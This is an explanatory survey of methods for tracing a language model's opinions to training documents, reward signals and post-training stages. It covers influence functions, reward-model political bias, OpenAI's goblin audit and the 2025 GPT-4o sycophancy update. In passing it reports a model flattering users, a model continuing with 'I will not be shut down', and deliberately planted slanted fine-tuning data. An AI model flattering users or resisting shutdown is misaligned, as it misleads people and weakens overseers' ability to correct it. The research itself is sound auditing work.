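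To test the survey's explanation directly, a developer could train two models from scratch, one on the original corpus and one on a version with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, then give both identical post-training and ask them the same political questions. This is feasible at small scale, since Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model took about nine hours to train on four multi-GPU machines. The result would show how much the overall political mix matters, but not which documents led to a particular answer about taxes. Narrower tools such as influence functions are better suited to that question.

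## Tracing one answer to particular training documents

To find out which documents led a model to argue for higher taxes on the wealthy, a developer could in principle remove one document from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether the probability of the answer had changed. If the probability fell, the document had supported the answer. Researchers call this *leave-one-out* retraining. They use it as the ideal for judging methods of *training-data attribution*, which score training examples by how much they contributed to a given output.

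Nobody can retrain a model without each document in turn, because a corpus of a billion documents would require a billion training runs. Removing a single editorial would also barely change the resulting model. Attribution methods instead use a model that has already been trained to estimate the effect of removing a document.

### The influence score

The best-known estimate uses *influence functions*. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much one data point affects a result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly less weight.

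Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z of a model with weights θ. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n documents. Now give one document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes the document. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression (its slope with respect to every weight) is zero. When ε changes a little, the weights have to move so that the gradient stays at zero, which means that

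H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, and H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by −1/n shows that removing the document moves the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Multiplying that movement by the gradient of the loss on the query q, which is the answer to be explained, gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, drop it and arrive at the usual score:

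influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The document gradient describes how training on the document pushes the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the training data keeps a weight close to its current value, so one document can't change it much. The query gradient describes how much the answer's probability depends on each weight.

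A positive score means that the document supported the answer, because removing the document would raise the loss on the answer and make it less likely. A negative score means that the document made the answer less likely. Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to a document instead of removing it.

A model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query gradient is (2, 1).

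| | Document A, gradient (2, 0) | Document B, gradient (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient similarity | 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Influence score | 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

If the Hessian is left out, document A seems twice as important as document B, but including it reverses the ranking. Document A affects a weight that matters more to the answer, but the other documents keep that weight close to its current value, so removing A changes little.

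The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. The loss of a neural network also has flat or downward-curving directions in which the inverse Hessian is undefined or misleading. The standard fix is to add a small constant to the curvature, but this changes what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the score as a measure of how the trained model would respond to more or less weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

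### Choosing the query for an opinion

Suppose the query is the sentence "I agree that taxes on the wealthy should rise". Its loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient reflects everything the model needs to write the sentence, including English grammar and the vocabulary of taxation. An encyclopedia article on income tax might score high because it helps the model write about taxes, but it would help just as much with "I disagree that taxes on the wealthy should rise".

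The query should therefore be a contrast between the two answers. For each document, the developer subtracts its influence on "disagree" from its influence on "agree". In a made-up example, the encyclopedia article scores 6 on both answers, and a trade union pamphlet scores 3 on "agree" and 1 on "disagree". The article's contrast is 0 and the pamphlet's is 2. Ranking by "agree" alone would put the article first, even though only the pamphlet favours one side.

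Grammar experiments suggest that this precaution is sometimes essential. Sindlinger and colleagues traced a model's preference for "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". To find the relevant training sentences, they had to query with the contrast between the two sentences rather than with the correct one alone. For some other grammatical patterns, both kinds of query gave similar rankings.

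To combine many questions, Dai and colleagues calculate a margin m for each pair of sentences, which is the log-probability of the preferred sentence minus that of the alternative. Their loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), so each pair's gradient has a weight of σ(−m). This weight is 0.5 when the model gives both sentences equal probability but only 0.018 when m is 4. That suits a study of weakly learned grammar, but a developer who used this loss to explain a firm opinion would give the least weight to the questions where the opinion is firmest. Using m itself instead of the loss weights all pairs equally.

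For opinions, documents that taught the model to agree with any statement could also get the highest scores. To correct for this, as when measuring a stance, the query should be half the difference between the margin on the statement and the margin on its negation.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. The gradients are also a problem because each document's gradient has one number for every weight. Researchers compress gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter list and roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale all gradients to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking.

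They compare three common ways of handling the Hessian:

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Cost in addition to one gradient per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | None |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from the compressed gradients of documents and queries | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Approximates the curvature of each layer with two small matrices | One pass over the training data, with more computation |

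For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table of curvatures would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two matrices that have about 34 million entries in total. This reduction depends on assuming that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back through it.

All three methods need a gradient for every document they score, and computing one takes about as much work as training on the document once. Scoring an entire corpus would therefore take nearly as much work as another training run, so researchers usually score a sample. They can store and reuse the compressed gradients, so each additional query takes little computation.

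Text matching takes much less computation and doesn't use the model's weights. *BM25*, a formula from search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and displays the documents containing them. It searches a prebuilt index, so results arrive in seconds. A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but the document may not have affected the answer. The model may have learned the same thing from thousands of other documents, including editorials that argue for the same tax in different words.

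### Checking whether the scores are right

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. The highest-scoring passages often resembled the query more in surface features than in meaning. Laura Ruis and colleagues later tested models with 7 and 35 billion weights on factual questions. A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

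These results are hard to interpret. If a high-scoring document lacks the answer, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned from that document indirectly. To distinguish these explanations, Sindlinger and colleagues created cases in which they knew which part of the data was responsible.

The researchers chose a property that a program can recognise in text, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact linking two names. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model got a test item right and the second got it wrong, the removed sentences had probably made the difference. For those items alone, they ranked training sentences by influence contrast and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

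The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers sampled 5 million sentences for attribution. The table shows the results for their largest models. The last column shows the best of the three methods.

| Property | Accuracy with full corpus | Accuracy with property removed | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
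| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Sentences with the property nearly always had a higher average score than sentences without it, but most of the ten highest-scoring sentences may still lack the property.

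Many of the others were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. When the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, the ranking often gave sentences about Paris that don't mention France. Some of these results were an artefact of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. About 22% of the sentences had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

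BM25, a word-search method, found the right sentences for "himself" 100% of the time, because the two test sentences differ only by the word that the relevant training sentences contain. It matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on everything else. A word search can beat a method that needs more computation when a distinctive word identifies the relevant training text, but no such word identifies the text behind a view on taxation.

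Filtering out facts was also less effective than filtering out grammar. The full model got a fact right and the filtered model got it wrong in only 261 cases for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the other. Removing sentences about Warsaw even helped the model name the capital of the Czech Republic, because it was less likely to answer "Warsaw" by mistake. Trying to remove the source of one opinion could have similar side effects on others.

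The experiment used small models of one design and only one training run for each amount of data, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial models. It also tested the methods under unusually good conditions, because the researchers knew the correct answer, had a matching wrong answer, and could check the result against a second model. A developer investigating a chatbot's opinion on taxes may have none of these advantages.

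### Removing one document or a whole group

Leave-one-out retraining can miss documents that matter together. Suppose two newspapers print the same editorial. Removing either copy changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the argument from the other. Both copies therefore look unimportant, even though removing them together could have a large effect. The same problem arises on a subject like taxation, where the training data repeats the same arguments many thousands of times.

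Dai and colleagues tested the effect of removing groups of training sentences. They trained five models, each with about 67 million weights, on sentences from Wikipedia and examined 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model from scratch. For comparison, they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and without 60,000 sentences selected by vocabulary using BM25.

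Removing the influential group reduced accuracy more than removing the random group for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. The test used sentence pairs that were not used to choose the group, so the effect generalized beyond the examples behind the ranking. The effect was also fairly specific, since deleting the evidence for one phenomenon reduced accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

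For five phenomena, there were enough direct examples to delete 60,000 of them instead, and this did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. Direct examples were also a minority of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, at most 34.1% for one phenomenon and under 19% for the other 14.

If opinions work the same way, a model trained without any editorials calling for taxes on the wealthy might still support such taxes almost as much, because it could learn that opinion from text about inequality, public services or the lives of billionaires. A result about grammar is limited evidence about politics, but it makes it risky to assume that the documents that state an opinion are the ones that taught it. It also suggests that influence scores are more useful for choosing a group of documents to test by retraining than for identifying a single document responsible for the opinion.

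### Planted opinions about Joe Biden

Training starts from random weights and shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show how much this randomness affects attribution. In one test with images of handwritten digits, they changed only the order of two training images. An image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

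Averaging over several runs doesn't fully solve this. Suppose removing one example always improves accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another improves it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but a developer who retrains once will probably notice only the first.

Panda and colleagues therefore ask how easily one could tell, from the model's behavior, whether training had included an example. Any such test has a rate of false alarms α and a rate of misses β. They combine the two into

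μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. A test with 5% false alarms and 20% misses gives μ = 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.48. If the test can do no better than guessing, μ is zero. To avoid hundreds of training runs, their method, f-INE, uses many checkpoints from a single run. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient of the test question with the gradients of a batch that includes the example and a batch that doesn't. The score depends on how far apart the two resulting distributions are.

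The main test with a language model concerned political opinions. The researchers took LIMA, a small collection of example conversations, and added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden and 50 with a negative slant on abortion. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined set. One of the added answers accurately lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then says critics see them as "more about optics than effective change". After fine-tuning, negative answers to the test questions increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

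f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted Biden examples in the most influential fifth of the training examples. LESS, which averages gradient similarities over training, ranked 44% of them there, and a random ranking would put 20% there. Scores from f-INE also varied much less across three training runs than scores from LESS. One story about Biden's childhood, with a few cynical remarks, scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS, because it mattered at only some checkpoints and averaging hid its effect.

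This is one of the more direct demonstrations that attribution can find the source of a political slant, but the conditions were easy. LIMA has about 1,000 examples, so the top fifth contains roughly 200, including about 30 planted ones about Biden. A person could read those 200 in an afternoon, whereas the top fifth of a pretraining dataset would be hundreds of millions of documents. The planted examples were also recent, concentrated and written for one purpose. The test used only ten questions for each subject.

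### How much the methods agree

If different methods ranked documents the same way, a developer could use the one that needs the least compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven open models with up to 8 billion weights separately on each of five datasets, then used every method to score 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

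The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, and shared words. Agreement was moderate to high on most measures within a family but low across families, and this pattern was similar for all seven models. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text similarity.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could be used to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and text similarity. Even within the gradient family, the overall rankings from plain similarity and the version with a Hessian had negligible correlation, although the two methods represented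 the documents in similar ways. The Hessian correction also reversed the ranking in the example with two weights.

The low agreement means that a list of influential documents depends heavily on the method used to make it. It doesn't show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to find out. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and publish the result that supports the claim they want to make. This would be tempting when an answer is politically sensitive. A company could present a list full of academic papers, and a critic could present one full of partisan blogs, for the same answer from the same model.

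### Asking about a concept

Many different sentences can express the same opinion, so *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a concept instead of a single answer. It represents the concept as a direction v in the model's activations. The strength of the concept in a text x is the dot product v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations for x. The method uses the gradient of this dot product as the query gradient and leaves the rest of the influence formula mostly unchanged.

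In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice and odd remarks about identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions connected the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the query was instead a direction for "evil", the top examples were about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which are much closer to what the researchers wanted to explain.

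They tested the rankings on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, including one of extreme opinions. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence lowered the ratings more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on the whole dataset.

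Scoring 1,000 examples with concept influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. Neither figure includes computing the inverse Hessian. A shortcut that multiplies each example's activations by the direction took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with a dataset of mathematical mistakes. Researchers use similar shortcuts with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, to screen data before training.

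For the tax question, a developer could look for a direction that represents support for redistribution and trace it to training documents. Kowal and colleagues tested evil and sycophancy (flattering the user), not political positions. The result would depend on how precisely the direction represented support for redistribution. If it also represented academic language, the trace would lead back to academic papers regardless of their position on redistribution.

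### Working from subsets

Researchers can measure the effects of many overlapping groups of documents and work out which documents would explain them, instead of estimating each document's effect separately. Suppose documents A and B together have an effect of 3 on an answer, and so do documents A and C. The simplest explanation is that A has an effect of 3 and the others have none.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) do this in *STRIDE* with up to 1,000 groups and millions of documents. Because there are far more unknowns than measurements, they choose the explanation with the smallest total influence, which usually assigns all the influence to a few documents. Instead of retraining the model for each group, they learn small adjustments to the model's activations that imitate the effect of training on that group.

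On a model with 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 52 hours for LoGRA, a gradient method, and 116 hours for AirRep, which learns to score documents from their text. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating predicted effects with the actual effects of training on different subsets, so a perfect method would score 1. STRIDE scored highest of the methods they tested on pretraining, but only 0.16 to 0.18 across four model sizes.

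A low score like this makes individual explanations hard to trust. Given the start of a sentence about humans shutting it down, OLMo 2 7B continued with "I will not be shut down". STRIDE ranked a legal guide for contractors during a US government shutdown as the most influential text. The guide may have made the phrase "shut down" more likely, but it would be a mistake to present it as the source of the defiant response.

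### Why opinions are harder to trace than facts

The test by Sindlinger and colleagues works only if particular training examples carry the relevant property and a program can filter them out. Even facts only partly met these conditions, and political opinions meet both less well. No search pattern finds every text that makes a reader more sympathetic to a wealth tax, and classifiers like those of Ceron and colleagues miss many left-leaning articles, so a filtered corpus would still contain much of the relevant text.

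A stance may also come from millions of texts, each with a tiny effect. Suppose a model's margin in favour of "agree" is 2, and a million documents contribute equally to it, so each accounts for 0.000002. Even a perfect tracing method would give them all the same score, and the top ten would be arbitrary. Removing those ten would change the margin by 0.00002, far less than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

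Methods that look for a few important documents can be misleading in this situation. In the example with three documents, the measurements would be the same if documents 2 and 3 each had an effect of 3 and document 1 had none. The method would still select document 1, because that explanation has the smaller total. The assumption that few documents matter is reasonable for an obscure fact but probably false for a common political view.

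Experiments on writing style illustrate influence that is spread across many training texts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly train two copies of a finished model on its own answer, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. They rank training texts by how much each text's loss differs between the two copies. They then take one training step on the top-ranked texts and measure how much the answer's probability changes.

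For a model trained on Wikipedia, the change was 134% with the single top text and 77% with the top 20. For a model trained on novels and other literary works, it was 98% with one text and 471% with 20. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that a style usually comes from many passages, while one text can be enough for a fact. A political slant is probably more like a style. Their ranking is also weak for this purpose because it uses the absolute size of the change, so an essay for the tax and an essay against it could both rank highly.

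Opinions are easier to trace when they have an identifiable source. Waight and colleagues could recognise Chinese state media by its copied wording and then test its effect. Planted examples about Biden are traceable for a similar reason. A developer could use the same approach for opinions on taxes if they suspected a specific source, such as one think tank's publications. Retraining a small model to test the effect of those publications would give firmer evidence than reading the ten highest-scoring documents.

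Most of these methods require both the training data and the weights, so outsiders can't apply them to ChatGPT or Claude. Even with full access, the methods will rank some pretraining documents highest whether or not those documents had much influence on the answer. For example, if raters rewarded the model for recommending a tax increase, an attribution method applied to the pretraining text would still return a plausible list of articles about tax. Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, an opinion learned that way may have no source document.

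## Finding the training stage or reward behind a tendency

Even an opinion with no source document arose at some point in training. Developers can look for that point by auditing their records. They save *checkpoints* (copies of the weights) during training, and they can also keep the reward signals, the fine-tuning examples and samples of what the finished model tells users.

To audit an opinion on taxes, a developer would ask each checkpoint whether taxes on the wealthy should rise and note when the answers change. They would then score pairs of answers, one for the increase and one against, to see which one each reward signal favors. Splitting live traffic by product, language or personality setting would show where the one-sided answers are concentrated. Searching the fine-tuning data would show whether the examples contain the same opinion.

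OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an audit of a verbal habit, which is easier to trace than a political opinion.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

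The company then looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" added a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the rate relative to the average:

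- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average
- Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average

Goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often under Nerdy as elsewhere (26.7 / 0.34). The mentions would probably have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion. But the concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt calling for playful language could be enough to produce the mentions, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

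Next, OpenAI examined answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If mentioning creatures had made no difference to the score, the figure should have been around half. The percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The higher scores may also have come from the jokes in those answers rather than the goblins themselves. The effect on training would be similar, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including any goblins in it.

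The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't by itself explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit that a developer rewards in one context can spread to others.

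The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often use existing models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never offered it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a stopgap, it also told its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

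### How strong the evidence is

The evidence fits together well, but settling the matter would require training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The rise in mentions during training could partly reflect other rewards or data used at the same time.

Mentions of goblins fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but the drop doesn't test the effect of the reward either. If former Nerdy users had started seeing goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their earlier level without any change in the weights. The drop shows that the personality setting mattered, but it gives little evidence of how the model learned to associate that setting with goblins.

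An opinion would be harder to audit. A program can count "goblin" in millions of answers by searching for the string, though even this takes some judgment, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. With opinions, every step of the audit would need a person or another model to judge which side each answer takes. It would also be harder to tell which difference between two answers changed the reward. Two answers can be almost identical except for a goblin, but answers for and against a tax also differ in evidence, tone and length, any of which could affect the score. OpenAI also knew roughly how many goblins there should be, whereas people don't agree on how often a chatbot should favour higher taxes.

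### When rewards act together

Checking one reward at a time can miss a cause, because training combines several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models with weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

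In a made-up example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer's combined score is higher by 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's combined score is higher by 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02 points, so training now encourages flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

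OpenAI had tested the changes individually, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. The model with all the changes did well in the company's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

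Restoring the old version made the answers more balanced, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could train models with different combinations of the changes, but four changes already allow 16 combinations. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment".

Sycophancy could also hide a political problem from an audit. A model that supports higher taxes when a union organiser asks and opposes them when a business owner asks might appear neutral on average. The tester would have to vary the user's stated politics as well as the question.

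### Checking rewards for political preferences

If the reward comes from a *reward model*, a model trained on human comparisons, an auditor can test it directly by comparing its scores for matching statements from the left and the right. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models this way in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

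Taxes were an exception. In a regression across the three models, right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 points higher than left-leaning ones on taxation, but about 1.4 points lower on climate change. A developer who saw only the overall average might wrongly blame the reward model for a chatbot's support for taxing the rich. The statements could also bias the test, for example if GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning ones more persuasively.

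To see whether the lean came from raters' opinions, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without them. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. Differences in writing style between the true and false statements didn't explain most of the effect, and the researchers did not determine its source. The lean may already have been in Pythia, since its pretraining corpus leans left.

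An auditor can also examine the comparisons human raters made between answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this without guessing in advance what raters like. It converts both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each input with only a few of its available features, breaks down this difference using about four of 32 features for a typical pair. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

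In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, answers that asserted definite opinions won 8 percentage points less often. Answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 points less often, while those with a neutral and formal tone won 9 points more often. Training on these comparisons would probably discourage both partisan answers and refusals. Other datasets contain different preferences. In Community Alignment, for example, raters chose answers that emphasised sustainability 34 points less often, a preference that could conceivably influence a model's answers about environmental policy.

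These are correlations, so the described feature may not be the reason for the raters' choices, but a model can still learn to imitate it. Movva and colleagues also tested one feature by changing the data. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even when the alternative was harmful. When Movva and colleagues corrected the labels of harmful examples and trained on the new data, safety scores improved by 37%.

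The method can only find a preference for something that differs between the paired answers. If both answers to a tax question support an increase, the rater's choice may train the model to be clearer or more polite, but it provides almost no information about which side to take.

### Following a stance through post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics including abortion, immigration and economic policy. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. People who checked 100 answers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

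They measured how far the average probabilities shifted and how early in training this happened. Supervised fine-tuning had a large and quick effect. On immigration, training the 3-billion-weight Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

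The two datasets differ in much the same way. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca supported the topic. About 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples resembled refusals, so the model learned in large part to avoid the question, as GPT-3.5 often did in the original conversations.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the models on two standard preference datasets. Support for abortion rose by only 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the training method, but support for action on climate change rose by up to 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved Llama on immigration. They conclude that this training barely changed the models' stances, which fits the abortion result better than the climate result.

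Preference training had little effect in some cases, partly because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. To test answers that disagreed, the researchers had a large Qwen model write supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. They trained one version of each model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones, using three common algorithms. *PPO* trains a separate reward model and penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. *DPO* trains directly on the pairs and measures how each answer's probability changes relative to the starting model. *SimPO* also trains on the pairs but doesn't compare against the starting model, and it largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

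The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the 3-billion-weight Llama after WildChat:

| Topic | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | Support | −0.02 | +0.77 | +0.34 |
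| Progressive economic and social policies | Oppose | +0.06 | +0.63 | +0.01 |

With DPO, preference training could largely replace the stance that came from fine-tuning. The shift of 0.90 against abortion doesn't fit Bhatia and colleagues' argument that DPO moves a model only part of the way toward a stance that was unlikely at the start. PPO sometimes has a sizeable effect too, and in another of their setups it raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. A developer therefore can't rule out preference training as the source of a stance without checking the data and the algorithm.

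### What the reward inherits from the base model

The penalty for moving away from the starting model means that the finished chatbot's stance depends on both its earlier stance and the reward. In the ideal solution of this kind of training, the log-odds of answer A over answer B are

log-odds after = log-odds before + β (r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and a higher β means a weaker penalty. If a model starts out favouring a tax increase by 3 to 1 and the reward scores both sides equally, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If β is 1 and the reward scores the opposing answer one point higher, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

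Pretraining clearly affects the first term. It can also affect the reward, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a list that psychologists had validated. *Agency* words, such as "success", concern individual achievement, and *communion* words, such as "love", concern relationships.

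Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The underlying Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before any post-training.

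To rule out different training data as the explanation, Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

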